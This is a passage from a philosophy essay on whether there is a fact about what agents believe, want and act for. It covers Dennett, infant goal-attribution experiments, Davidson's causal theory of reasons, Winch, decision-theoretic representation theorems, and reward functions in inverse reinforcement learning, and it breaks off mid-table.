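Sometimes neither of two interpretations is better than the other. In Dennett's example, Brown and Jones attribute slightly different beliefs and desires to Ella, and each bets on what she will do next. Suppose their first 100 bets turn out as follows.

| | Jones right | Jones wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Brown right** | 70 | 10 |
| **Brown wrong** | 10 | 10 |

Each interpreter wins 80 bets and treats the other 20 as noise. Dennett thinks that if neither can improve his predictions by studying his losses, each has found a different, real pattern in Ella's behaviour, and no deeper fact determines which interpretation describes her real beliefs.

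Dennett says the same about a case in which Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones does not. If she does kill herself, Jones can count this as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about what she would order for dinner. Dennett accepts that a closer look at Ella just before her death would favour Brown's prediction, but not that it would prove Brown right, because these details are not visible from the intentional stance.

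This is more radical than Davidson's comparison with temperature scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. It also differs from Quine's case, where both translations fit everything the speaker would do. Brown and Jones make different predictions, so a third interpreter might predict better than either. Dennett has to assume that nobody could do this by attributing beliefs and desires, and that only studying Ella's brain would improve the predictions. That is possible, but his example assumes it without giving evidence for it.

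Dennett thought that radically different interpretations of a human being would almost never be equally good in practice. In 2018, he wrote that one interpretation is sometimes substantially better, but that we shouldn't count on it (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

### Infants and the jumping ball

We can also explain an action without mentioning the agent's mind. *Pro-social cognition* gives the example of Max, who is taking an umbrella. We could say that he wants to stay dry and believes an umbrella will help. But we could also say that he is taking it in order to stay dry, or because getting wet is unpleasant and an umbrella is a good way to prevent it.

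The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra think that infants understand actions in this simpler way, which they call the *teleological stance*. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues reported the first evidence in 1995, in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*. They used habituation, in which researchers repeat an event until infants lose interest, then change something and measure how long the infants look. Longer looking suggests that the infants did not expect what they saw.

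*Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) describes this experiment and later ones. The experiments in the table used computer animations of moving balls.

| What infants saw first | Change in the test | What they looked at longer | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ball jumps over a barrier to reach another ball | The barrier has gone | The same jump, rather than a straight path | 9 and 12 months |
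| A large ball follows a small one but goes round a gap that only the small one fits through | The gap is wider | The same detour, rather than a path through the gap | 12 months |
| The same chase, which continues off the screen | The rest of the scene is visible, and the small ball stops | The large ball going past, rather than stopping beside it | 12 months |
| A ball jumps over something that a screen hides | The screen has gone | An empty space, rather than a barrier | 12 months |

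In the jumping experiment, infants looked longer at the movement they had already seen many times, so they were not just reacting to a new movement. In a control experiment, other infants first saw the ball jump with the barrier behind it, so the jump served no purpose. These infants did not show the same difference in looking times.

Infants also respond to efficiency when they copy people. Csibra describes an experiment by Gergely and colleagues in which 14-month-olds watched a woman switch on a light by touching it with her forehead. Most infants copied her if her hands had been free, but only a minority did if she had been holding a blanket around her shoulders, as if they understood that she had used her head because her hands were busy.

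Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, propose that infants relate three things: the action, the goal state, and the physical constraints. An infant takes the end state to be the goal only if the action is the most reasonable way to reach it under those constraints. The infant can then use any two of the three to work out the third, as the experiments with the unseen goal and the hidden barrier suggest. On this view, "to get to the other side" is a complete answer to why the chicken crossed the road, and "it wanted to be on the other side" comes later in development. (Some philosophers hold that adults' reasons, too, explain actions without being their causes.)

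Csibra and Gergely admit that the looking times also fit a richer reading, in which infants think the ball *wants* to reach the other ball and *believes* it can't pass through the barrier. Since the ball's supposed beliefs match the facts, both readings predict the same expectations. Csibra and Gergely suggested testing children with autism, who have particular difficulty attributing mental states. If seeing goals requires attributing mental states, these children should have difficulty with goals too. Csibra later reported that people with autism attribute goals to animated shapes as typical children do. This is evidence that the ability to attribute goals can be intact when the ability to attribute mental states is impaired, but it doesn't establish which ability nine-month-olds are using.

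Csibra found that infants are more likely to attribute a goal to something that moves by itself, but that 9- and 12-month-olds still did so when the researchers had removed all signs of self-propulsion. Infants also do not seem to rely only on familiar human movements. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* describes a study in which infants of six to eight months looked longer at a needlessly roundabout reach than at an arm that snaked around an obstacle in a way no real arm could.

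The experiments support the teleological stance as an account of how infants interpret actions. They also suggest that explaining behaviour by goals can be useful to an interpreter who has no concept of belief. They don't show that the agents themselves have goals or lack mental content, since the balls were only shapes on a screen.

### Directed at a fly, without content

In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), the philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue that *basic minds*, including those of many animals and of infants before they learn to speak, are directed at things without having any content. By content they mean something that can be true or false, or accurate or inaccurate. On their view, a frog that snaps at a passing fly is directed at the fly, but nothing in the frog represents that a fly is there.

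Hutto and Myin reach this view by asking where content could come from. The number of rings in a tree varies with its age, but the rings are not true or false. Natural selection gives a frog's snapping response a purpose, because frogs have the response as a result of it catching flies for their ancestors. Hutto and Myin think this explains why the response is directed at flies rather than, say, shadows. But they see no way to derive truth and falsity from purposes, and they think truth and falsity arise only when creatures take part in shared practices such as language.

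The main objection is that a goal-directed response already has content. A frog that snaps at flies will also snap at a small dark pellet, which looks like a mistake. If the response can be mistaken, it seems to have a condition under which it is correct, and many philosophers think that having such a condition is all there is to having simple content.

Hutto and Myin can answer that something can fail in its purpose without being false. In a pollen allergy, for example, the immune system attacks something harmless. We might call this a mistake, but we don't think the immune system has a false belief about pollen. This is a good answer for the frog, but it is less convincing for an animal that combines information from several sources to find a new route home. To explain how the animal does this, we seem to need to mention how it takes its surroundings to be laid out.

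### Rosenberg: history without reasons

Alex Rosenberg, a philosopher of science, holds that even adult humans have no mental content. In *How History Gets Things Wrong* (2018), he argues that historians' explanations of actions in terms of people's beliefs and desires are false.

Rosenberg's argument starts from neuroscience. When a sea slug learns to withdraw its gill, the connections between its neurons change, and we can explain this without saying that the changes are *about* anything. Human learning involves many more neurons, but he argues that the basic processes are the same. Researchers can work out where a rat is from which of its brain cells are firing, but he thinks that the researchers, not the rat, treat the firing as information about a place. If no brain state is about anything, nobody has ever had a belief or desire with content. One of his examples is Hitler's declaration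 of war on the United States in December 1941, where he thinks historians are arguing about reasons that never existed.

The obvious reply is that explanations by belief and desire are too successful to be simply false. Dennett gave this reply to Richard Rorty, who doubted that the success was more than agreement among the people who use such explanations. Dennett points out that people have got rich by selling the patterns that astrologers see, but nobody has got rich by betting on them. By contrast, someone who hears a woman's side of a telephone call can predict that her husband will arrive within the hour with his boss and a bottle of wine. If the woman has no beliefs and her husband has no plans, we need another explanation of why this prediction is so reliable.

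Rosenberg thinks we explain behaviour by beliefs and desires because our ancestors had to predict what people near them would do next, and evolution favoured a method that was good enough for this. He thinks the method fails for history because historians can't check their guesses about the dead by seeing what they do next. He has a point, since many combinations of belief and desire would fit one declaration of war. But this underdetermination doesn't show that all the combinations are false. And if the method works on people nearby, it must be tracking something about them. Dennett would call this a real pattern and say that having beliefs consists in nothing more. Rosenberg's argument refutes him only if beliefs have to be brain states with contents of their own, which Dennett denies.

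### Acting on a mistake

Mistakes are hard to explain without content. Suppose Anna opens a drawer to get her keys, not knowing that her sister has moved them to the hall. Opening the drawer is a poor way to get the keys, given where they are. Csibra and Gergely accept that the teleological stance fails to explain such actions. They think children learn to attribute beliefs partly to deal with these cases, by treating the action as reasonable in an imagined situation where the keys are still in the drawer.

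Yet infants seem to take account of some false beliefs. *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research* describes an experiment in which a toy moved from one box to another. When two rabbits knew about the move, infants looked more at the rabbit that opened the new box (58% on average). When the rabbits falsely believed that the toy was still in the original box, infants looked more at the one that opened that box (57%). The preferences were small, but the difference between the two conditions was statistically significant, which suggests that the infants were keeping track of what the rabbits believed. The philosopher Zawidzki argues that success on non-verbal false-belief tests shows only that infants use an enhanced teleological stance, not that they attribute states with the core properties of beliefs.

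We could improve the stance by judging an action against the situation the agent last saw. This works for Anna, who left her keys in the drawer, but not for Malcolm's dog, which barks up the oak although the cat was never there. To explain why the dog is standing at the oak, we have to mention a situation that never existed.

Hutto and Myin could explain the dog's position by what caused it, since the dog saw the cat running towards the oak. But the dog might also have gone there because it heard a rustle in the leaves or because its owner pointed at the tree. Saying that the dog took the cat to be in the oak explains its position in all three cases, and lets us predict that the dog will lose interest if it sees the cat elsewhere. Rosenberg can describe what happens in the dog's brain and say that the dog fails to catch the cat, but he can't say that the dog was wrong about where the cat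 was.

Dennett's account handles mistakes most easily, because an interpreter can attribute a false belief and explain how the agent came to have it. But the account doesn't guarantee that there is always a fact about who made a mistake. Dennett describes two people who agree on everything a machine will do but disagree about which of its outputs are errors, because they disagree about what it is computing. He thinks there is no fact about which of them is right.

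An explanation of a mistake can succeed without settling exactly what the agent believed. Anna may have believed that the keys were in the drawer, or that they were where she had left them. Either belief would explain why she opened the drawer.

### Wanting something under one description

Oedipus wanted to hit the stranger on the road but did not want to hit his father, although they were the same man. The teleological stance can't distinguish these desires, because it relates an action to a state of the world, and hitting the stranger and hitting his father are the same state of the world. Adding constraints such as the width of the road doesn't help, because the difference lies in how Oedipus thinks of the man.

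Hutto and Myin can account for Oedipus, because he speaks a language and so can have contents. Their view is more useful for the frog. Philosophers have long argued about whether a frog represents its target as a fly, as food, or as a small dark thing. If the frog has no contents, it doesn't represent its target as anything, so philosophers don't need to choose among these options.

Rosenberg has to say that Oedipus did not want to hit the man under *any* description. But Oedipus would presumably have lowered his arm if he had been told who the man was, whether in a whisper, a shout or a letter, and whether by a servant or a priest. These messages have little in common physically, but he would have learned from any of them that the man was his father. A historian who could not mention this would miss what the messages share, as Dennett's Martians would.

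For Dennett, the difference between the two desires is real because it affects what Oedipus would do. An interpreter who said that Oedipus wanted to hit his father would fail to predict his horror at the truth. But other differences between descriptions would never affect his behaviour, such as whether he wanted to hit the man who had struck him or the man whose stick had struck him. Dennett's account gives no reason to think that one of these must be the correct description.

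## Is there a fact about which reason the agent acted on?

Suppose you poison Charles. You want to save him pain, and you also want him out of the way. Either wish would make sense of the poisoning, but you may have acted on only one of them. The example comes from Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001). He points out that you might be wrong about which motive made you do it, particularly if you like one of them better. If you can be wrong about this, it seems there must be a fact about which motive you acted on.

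### Having a reason and acting on it

Suppose a man exercises, wants to lose weight, and thinks exercise will help. All this could be true even if he is exercising only to keep a friend company. So when we say he exercised *because* he wanted to lose weight, we are saying more than that he had the wish and the belief. Davidson thought the extra claim was that the wish and the belief caused him to exercise, and he saw no satisfactory alternative. Fritts, in *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*, says the challenge for Davidson's opponents is to connect an agent's reasons with what she actually does, not only with what she ought to do.

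Many philosophers at the time thought that reasons explain actions in some other way. A. I. Melden, for example, held that we explain why a driver raises his arm by describing the movement as signalling a turn, which gives it a place in the familiar practice of driving. Davidson replied that the driver might be approaching a turn, know that he ought to signal and how, and still raise his arm for a different reason, such as to wave to someone.

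Davidson's paper also contains an answer to D'Oro's comparison with arson. She is right that giving a reason redescribes the action, but we often redescribe an event by mentioning its cause. If we call an injury a burn, for example, we are saying what caused it.

Davidson could treat reasons as causes without relying on Hempel's laws about what people with certain wishes tend to do. Suppose Tuesday's *Times* reports a hurricane on page 5, and Wednesday's *Tribune* reports the resulting catastrophe on page 13. Davidson thought some law must connect the two events, but it won't be a law about newspaper pages, and probably not one about hurricanes and catastrophes. Similarly, a farmer's reasons can cause him to leave the Dust Bowl even if no law connects such reasons with migration.

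Davidson makes a good case that there is sometimes a fact about which of two very different motives an agent acted on, but he gives much less support to the idea that each motive has an exact content. In another of his examples, James goes to church to please his mother. James may enjoy pleasing her or think it's his duty, and we can know his intention without knowing which. Davidson also notes that someone who wants to turn on a light doesn't want to do it at one precise moment or in one particular way, so countless actions would satisfy the desire.

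### The climber

Davidson later found a problem for his own view. In his example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This thought so unnerves him that his hold loosens. His belief and desire would have been a reason to let go, and they caused him to let go, but he didn't do it for that reason, or even intentionally.

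Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. The chain can also go wrong outside the agent's body. In an example from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong suggested that events must roughly follow the agent's plan. This excludes the pig case, because the man planned to kill with the bullet, but not the climber's, which goes wrong before his hand moves. Requiring the climber's first desire to cause a desire to loosen his hold doesn't help, because that desire could unnerve him too. Davidson concluded that reasons must cause an action "in the right way", and he despaired of saying what the right way was.

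Stueber thinks Davidson looked in the wrong place for the difference between acting for a reason and merely being caused to move by a desire. On his view, a desire is a reason for acting only because of how it fits with the person's other mental states, so we shouldn't expect to find the difference in some local feature of the causal chain from the desire to the hand's movement. If Stueber is right, someone could trace every event in that chain and still not know whether Davidson's climber let go for a reason.

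### What the agent would have done instead

According to teleological theories, the agent's reason is the end that the action served. Scott Sehon judges such explanations partly by what the agent would have done in other circumstances. *Free Will and Action Explanation*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, summarises his test: if someone does one thing to reach a goal, then, other things being equal, she would have done something else if the goal had required it.

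The test gives the right answer about the climber. Suppose he had tied the rope to his belt, so that he could get rid of the weight only by cutting the rope. A man who wanted to drop his companion, and was prepared to act on that desire, would have reached for his knife. The unnerved climber would just have lost his grip on the rope again.

Grigore (2022), in *Explaining Actions*, examines a similar theory by Arthur Collins, who compares an agent to a helmsman who keeps a boat on course by correcting for the wind and currents. Collins thinks ordinary actions are like this because the agent would have tried to overcome at least some obstacles. Grigore objects that Collins needs to say more clearly what counts as compensating for an obstacle. For instance, a boat stuck in a narrow channel will also point the same way in every wind, even though nobody is steering it.

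A teleologist can answer that the helmsman turns the wheel *in order to* stay on course, whereas the channel has no such purpose. But a causalist will ask what makes this true. George Wilson, another teleologist, defines an intentional action as one that someone does in order to do something. The course notes *Wilson's teleological alternative to causalism* suggest that Davidson would accept this and then analyse "in order to" in terms of beliefs and desires that cause the action in the right way. Löhrer (2006), in *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen*, considers the dispute a stalemate. Causalists have no causal account of what makes a causal chain deviant, and teleologists have difficulty with claims about what would have happened in other situations.

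### Testing the man at the pump

Anscombe holds that someone who is doing one thing to bring about another can't also accept that the first will prevent the second or fail to bring it about. So if the man at the pump in her example accepts that his pumping won't poison anyone, he can't be pumping in order to poison anyone.

The table gives four motives he might have and what he would do with each one in three situations. It assumes that he has only one of these motives, that he believes what he hears, and that nothing else changes.

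| What he is after | The pay stops | The well turns out to be clean | The household leaves, but his employer wants him to keep pumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| His wages | Stops | Carries on | Carries on |
| The deaths of the party chiefs | Carries on | Stops | Stops |
| Water for the household | Carries on | Carries on | Stops |
| His employer's approval | Carries on | Carries on | Carries on |

No two rows are the same, so the three tests together separate the four motives if the assumptions hold. But a conspirator might keep pumping from a clean well to avoid suspicion, or quit when the pay stops because he needs to earn a living. The observer would need more tests to find this out.

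More tests can also separate motives that look similar. Anscombe's conspirator wants good men in power. If the chiefs resigned and good men replaced them, he would no longer have a reason to poison the water, but a man who wanted revenge would carry on.

As with Oedipus, every test will give the same result for some finer descriptions of what the conspirator wants. For example, we could say that he wants the poison to kill the chiefs, or that he wants the chiefs to die of the poison.

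Someone who follows Quine can accept the whole table. On this view, the facts are the man's dispositions to carry on or stop, and "he wants his wages" is a useful summary of one row. There is no further fact about what he wants. The choice of motive still isn't arbitrary, because "he wants his wages" would badly summarise the dispositions of a man who would carry on without them.

The view has more trouble when a man has one motive in reserve. Suppose that Karl and Ivan would each pump for the wages alone or for the plot alone. This morning Karl is thinking only of his wages, and the plot would move him only if the pay stopped. The reverse is true of Ivan. Both would carry on if the pay stopped or if the well were clean, and each would stop only if he lost both motives. The tests therefore give the same result for both men, although they seem to be pumping for different reasons. Davidson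 describes a similar case in his work on freedom, in which a man does something because he chose to, although something else would have caused him to do it anyway.

Teleologists can look more closely at how the two men work. Perhaps Karl watches the clock and Ivan watches the house. If Karl's pay stopped, he might pause before he remembered the plot, while Ivan wouldn't pause at all. But these differences are also dispositions, so a follower of Quine can use them too. Karl and Ivan would have to be alike even in these small ways for the causal view to be the only one on which they had different reasons.

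The causal view is plausible when one of the motives is idle, as the plot is for Karl. But a man might have both motives in mind all morning, and then the only fact may be that he was pumping both for the wages and for the plot. Davidson's argument doesn't show that one of them must have been the real reason.

### The agent's own account

Defenders of re-enactment hold that an agent's reason for acting is the reasoning that makes the act what it is. They think the practical argument someone uses in deciding what to do is the same one that explains the action afterwards, and they deny that some reasons merely justify an action while others also cause it. But two practical arguments can lead to the same conclusion, so defenders of this view still have to say which one the agent used.

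The reason an agent acted on isn't always the one a reasonable person would have used. Grüne-Yanoff (2008), in *Action Explanations Are Not Inherently Normative*, discusses an experiment by Wason and Shapiro. People saw four cards marked A, B, 2 and 3, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They had to choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with an A has an even number on the other side. The most common choice was the A alone. Few people also chose the 3, although an A on its back would break the rule. Grüne-Yanoff explains the common choice by supposing that people reason forwards from the A, but not backwards from the odd number. A theorist who explains actions by re-enacting the agent's reasoning can follow this faulty reasoning too, but can't establish that people used it by showing that it was good.

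One answer, from Kietzmann's *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge* (2022), draws on Anscombe's idea of *practical knowledge*, the knowledge people have of what they are doing and why without observing themselves. On this proposal, the reason you acted on is the one you know in this way.

Kietzmann sees that self-deception is a problem for the proposal. In his example, Adrian gives money to Betty, who is in financial trouble, and sincerely believes he is doing it to help her, but his real motive is to appear generous. Davidson can say that the wish to appear generous caused the gift, while the wish to help only made sense of it.

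To deal with such cases, Kietzmann turns to the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. According to von Wright, the reason an agent acted on is the one in light of which we understand the action. Usually we can ask the agent. If we disagree with Adrian, it is because our explanation fits better with his character and the rest of his life. And if we persuade him, von Wright says, he connects his action with his motives in a new way rather than discovering a causal connection that was already there. Von Wright even wrote, admittedly exaggerating, that such an explanation is "neither true nor false".

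This gives too much weight to agreement. A persuasive friend might convince Adrian that he was showing off when in fact he was worried about Betty, and their agreement wouldn't make it true. Von Wright can reply that the friend's account has to fit the facts of Adrian's life. But two accounts might fit equally well, and then von Wright has no further fact to appeal to. Here his position is closer to Quine's than to the view that there is always one right answer.

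Kietzmann's better argument against Davidson is that Davidson's own radical interpreter never looks for causes, only for the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of everything an agent does. Davidson adds only afterwards that the reason the interpreter has found was also a cause. Hutto (1999), in *A cause for concern*, likewise argues that calling reasons causes doesn't help explain how we determine which reasons we act on.

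Davidson can answer that he was explaining what makes an explanation true, not how we find out that it is. A doctor can diagnose an infection from a fever and a rash, but the infection makes the diagnosis true. The reply is fair, but doctors can say what an infection is and how it produces a fever, whereas Davidson couldn't say how a reason has to cause an action. His account of what makes the explanation true is therefore incomplete.

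### Roth's charge against Winch

Paul Roth thinks many defenders of the human sciences rely on *meaning realism*, the view that words and actions have one correct meaning before anyone interprets them. He criticises Peter Winch, among others, who argued in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958) that all meaningful behaviour follows rules, and that social scientists must understand these rules as the people they study do.

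Roth's argument, as Ahlskog and D'Oro present it, applies Quine's conclusion about translation. Researchers can discover the rules a society follows only if discovering a rule differs from imposing one. But Roth finds no fact that makes this difference, either in behaviour or through introspection. If we have no reason to think there is a unique set of rules, we can't say that social science aims to discover it. Researchers should instead look for the simplest account that fits the evidence, as other scientists do.

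Some of Winch's defenders reply that he knew rules could be flexible and varied. Ahlskog and D'Oro think this concedes too much, because it still treats rules as entities, even if flexible ones. They argue that Winch was describing a form of explanation, not making a claim about what exists. Social scientists look for rules and reasons because that is what it means to explain an action, just as physicists look for causes because that is what it means to explain an event in physics. Neither has to believe in a special realm where rules or causes exist.

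They also deny that researchers impose the rules. Winch contrasts the idea of war with the idea of gravity. A falling apple has no idea of gravity, which belongs only to the physicist's explanation. But people whose country is at war think there are things they must and must not do because of it. We can't describe what they are doing without the idea of war, even if some of them are conscientious objectors. Similarly, Winch complains that Max Weber's description of factory workers receiving pieces of metal and exchanging them for other objects leaves out the idea of money, which connects the workers with their employers and the shops.

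Ahlskog and D'Oro also use Sören Stenlund's argument that Quine's linguist depends on rules from the start. To test a translation of "Gavagai", she has to recognise when two villagers have uttered the same sentence. Their utterances may differ in pitch, tone and rhythm, and she can't tell which differences matter unless she knows something about the rules of the language. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks the linguist can begin with bare sounds. But she might learn which sounds count as the same sentence and still find two translations that fit everything the villagers say.

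Roth supports his case with Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, and another defence draws on the philosopher John McDowell's reply to Kripke. Kripke imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57, and who now answers "125" when asked for 68 plus 57. Everything this person has done so far also fits a strange rule that agrees with addition for smaller numbers but gives 5 here. Kripke's sceptic concludes that there was no fact about which rule the person was following. McDowell replies that Kripke creates the puzzle by assuming that understanding a rule always means interpreting it, so that each interpretation needs another. McDowell thinks someone who has learned arithmetic just knows how to go on, as someone who has learned to use signposts walks the way they point. On this view, people who share a practice can recognise what others mean, and no mental object has to underlie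 their behaviour.

### Which rule was the agent following?

These replies answer the charge that Winch believed in hidden entities. They help much less in deciding between two rules that both fit what someone did, or between two reasons for doing it, as with Caesar at the Rubicon.

Grüne-Yanoff gives the historical case of breastfeeding in southern Germany in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Most mothers in a village did the same thing, but customs varied widely from place to place. The proportion of mothers who never breastfed differed by up to 30 per cent between neighbouring regions, and infant deaths were higher where that proportion was higher. One woman who moved to Bavaria from the north and kept to her own custom met with condemnation and threats. A mother who didn't breastfeed might have thought the custom binding, feared what her neighbours would do, or simply copied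 other women.

Grüne-Yanoff thinks that most of the women were copying other women, because the custom survived evidence that it was harmful and reports of social pressure were rare. This is plausible but not conclusive, since neighbours seldom have to threaten anyone if nearly everyone conforms. It would help to know what women from these villages did after they moved to places where breastfeeding was normal. A woman who had feared her old neighbours would have been free to change, and one who had copied other women would have had different women to copy. A woman who thought the custom was binding would have been more likely to keep following it.

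Ahlskog and D'Oro would leave this question to historians. They say it is an empirical question whether a society's rules are simple or complex, and they can say the same about which rule a particular person followed. This answer is sensible if some evidence would favour one rule over the other, even if nobody collected it. But Quine asked about rival interpretations that fit all possible evidence. If two rules would always lead the women to act and to criticise one another in the same way, neither Winch's account of explanation nor McDowell's account of rules gives a reason to think they followed one rather than the other.

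## What choices can show about beliefs, goals and rationality

Quine never produced a realistic pair of rival translations, but rival accounts of someone's choices are easy to construct. Economists and computer scientists use numbers to represent how strongly agents believe and want things, and they can prove which sets of numbers fit all the choices an agent would make.

### Measuring belief and desire

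When we already know what people mean, we can use Frank Ramsey's method of separating belief from desire, which relies on their choices alone. Davidson could not use it. Ramsey only sketched the method, but Bradley (2004) reconstructs it in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*. Suppose Ruth might win a week in Rome, a week in Paris or nothing. Ramsey begins by looking for a proposition that makes no difference to how much she values anything else, such as that there is a dust storm on Mars. Ruth prefers Rome to nothing, but she doesn't mind whether she gets Rome if there is a storm and nothing if there isn't, or the other way round. She must think the storm is as likely as not, because otherwise she would want to get Rome in whichever case she thought more likely.

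Ramsey then uses the storm to measure what Ruth wants. We can set the value of getting nothing at 0 and the value of Rome at 100. If she is indifferent between Paris for certain and an even chance of Rome or nothing, Paris is worth 50. A prize she values the same as an even chance of Paris or Rome is worth 75, and repeating this halving makes the scale as fine as we like.

With this scale, Ramsey can measure her other beliefs. Suppose Ruth would be equally happy with a prize worth 75 and with an offer of Rome if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't. If *b* is her confidence in rain, then

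*b* × 100 + (1 − *b*) × 0 = 75,

so *b* is 0.75. This step assumes that a week in Rome is worth as much to her if it rains tomorrow as if it doesn't.

Ramsey's sketch includes a *representation theorem*, which shows that if someone's preferences obey certain axioms, numbers for belief and desire can represent those preferences. One axiom is that Ruth can compare any two prospects. Another is that if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C. The axioms also require that there is always a prospect halfway in value between any two others. The numbers for desire are then unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature.

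The method assumes that Ruth chooses whatever has the highest expected value. Ramsey admitted that this theory didn't fit all the facts but thought it a useful approximation. Bradley defends him by arguing that all measurement relies on some theory of what we are measuring. That defence is fair, but if Ruth chooses in some other way, the method may still produce numbers that will be wrong.

Leonard Savage proved the best-known theorem of this kind in 1954. In his theory, an act assigns an outcome to every state of the world. Carrying an umbrella, for example, leads to one outcome if it rains and another if it doesn't. If Ruth's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, there are probabilities *p* and values *u* such that she likes act *f* at least as much as act *g* exactly when

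Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*)) ≥ Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*g*(*s*)),

where each sum runs over all the states *s*. As Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, explains, the standard statement of the theorem adds that the probabilities are unique and the values are unique apart from zero and unit.

The axioms are demanding. Ruth must rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including absurd ones such as getting soaked by the rain only if it stays dry. And if two acts have the same outcome in some state, that outcome must not affect her choice between them. Even someone who meets these demands may have different beliefs from the ones the theorem assigns her.

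### Ruth's umbrella

Suppose Ruth takes an umbrella. We could explain her choice by saying that she thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, or that she is 80% confident of rain but values the outcomes differently than in the first explanation.

| | Belief in rain | Belief in dry | Umbrella if rain | Umbrella if dry | No umbrella if rain | No umbrella if dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
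| First account | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Second account | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 | 12.5 |

On the first account, the expected value of taking the umbrella is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, and that of leaving it is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. On the second, the expected value of taking it is 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 3, and that of leaving it is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 12.5 = 2.5. Both accounts predict that she takes it, because taking it has the higher expected value by 0.5.

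They also agree on every other choice Ruth could make. Let *p* be her probabilities on the first account, and let *q* be any other probabilities that give every state some chance. In each state *s*, replace the value *u*(*x*) of every outcome *x* with

*v*(*x*, *s*) = *u*(*x*) × *p*(*s*) / *q*(*s*).

Then *q*(*s*) × *v*(*x*, *s*) equals *p*(*s*) × *u*(*x*), so every expected value stays the same. For Ruth, we multiply every value for rain by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and every value for dry weather by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

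Savage's theorem rules out the second account by assuming that an outcome has the same value in every state. The first account can meet this condition even though the umbrella is worth 4 in rain and 2 in dry weather, since keeping the rain off and carrying an umbrella for nothing are different outcomes. Eating a slice of cake, however, is the same outcome in both states. If the cake is worth 5 in any weather on the first account, it is worth 3.125 in rain and 12.5 in dry weather on the second. If we assume that the weather makes no difference to the value of cake, we have to reject the second account.

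Ruth's choices can't test this assumption. Suppose we offer her cake if it rains or cake if it stays dry, and she doesn't mind which. On the first account, she thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely and values the cake equally in both. On the second, she thinks rain is four times as likely as dry weather but values the cake only a quarter as much when it rains. Two of Savage's axioms were supposed to make values independent of the state. Roughly, they require Ruth to rank outcomes the same way in every state, and to prefer betting on the same event whatever the prize. The second account satisfies both, because it multiplies all the values in a state by the same number. Baccelli points out that we could attribute the same probabilities to everyone who satisfies the axioms, however differently they behave.

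Baccelli adds that, within each state, both accounts give Ruth the same ranking of outcomes and the same ranking of the differences in value between them. So her choices show most of what economists usually want to know about her desires, but hardly anything about how likely she thinks it is to rain.

An agent's choices can't even show that she thinks something is impossible. Suppose Ruth ignores every bet that pays out only if an asteroid destroys the Earth. She may be certain that no asteroid will, or she may think that money would be worthless to her if one did.

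A similar problem arises when someone's acts affect what is likely to happen. A manager may think that working harder makes a profit more likely, but dislike the effort. Baccelli shows that such effects on probability and value can cancel out, so someone chooses exactly as if neither existed.

### Different beliefs or different notation?

Davidson compared rival interpretations to temperature scales, and the comparison fits some rival accounts of Ruth's choices well. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives an example that multiplies all of an agent's probabilities by 10, so that certainty is 10 rather than 1. All the expected values become ten times as large, so their order stays the same. Another example, from the philosopher Lyle Zynda, uses a scale from 1 to 10 and changes the rule for combining beliefs with values to match.

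The paper contrasts two views of such cases. *Constructivists* think that preferences are basic and that probabilities are only a way of describing patterns in them, so they can say that both accounts of Ruth's umbrella describe the same facts. *Realists* think her degrees of belief are real psychological states that help cause her preferences. They needn't think one set of numbers is uniquely correct, but the two accounts differ on whether she thinks rain more likely than dry weather, and changing the scale doesn't remove that difference. The paper defends a version of realism that treats the change of scale from 1 to 10 as mere notation and the two accounts of the umbrella as different psychological claims.

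It treats attitudes to risk in the same way. Someone who bets as if a ticket had a 25% chance of winning may be 25% confident that it will win, or she may be 50% confident but so cautious that she gives this chance only half its weight. In the simplest version of this example, the cautious person's confidence in winning and in losing add up to more than 100%, but other versions avoid this. A realist would say that the doubtful person and the cautious one differ, even if they always make the same bets.

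The paper's distinction seems right. Whether a different set of numbers is just different notation depends on what we think the numbers describe, and a theorem about preferences can't determine that.

### Policies and reward functions

Computer scientists study a similar problem for agents that act over many steps. An agent's *policy* is the rule that determines its action in each situation, and a *reward function* assigns a number to each situation or step to represent the agent's goals. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer the reward function from the agent's behaviour. Researchers have used it to study animals and have begun to apply it to language models.

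Suppose a mouse in a maze can step straight into its nest, for a reward of 3, or go through a passage to some cheese, for a reward of 8. If each step of delay halves a reward's value, the route to the cheese is worth 0 + ½ × 8 = 4, so the mouse goes for the cheese. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected total of these discounted rewards.

If every reward is zero, every policy earns the same total, so every policy is optimal. Whatever the mouse does, its behaviour is therefore consistent with it caring about nothing.

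Rewards can also change in ways that are harder to notice. Choose a number Φ(*s*) for each place *s* in the maze, called its *potential*, with 0 for the places where a route ends. If γ is the discount factor (½ in this case), add

γ × Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

to the reward for going from *s* to *s*′. Suppose the passage has a potential of 6 and everywhere else has 0.

| Step | Old reward | Added | New reward |
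|---|---|---|---|
| Start to nest | 3 | 0 | 3 |
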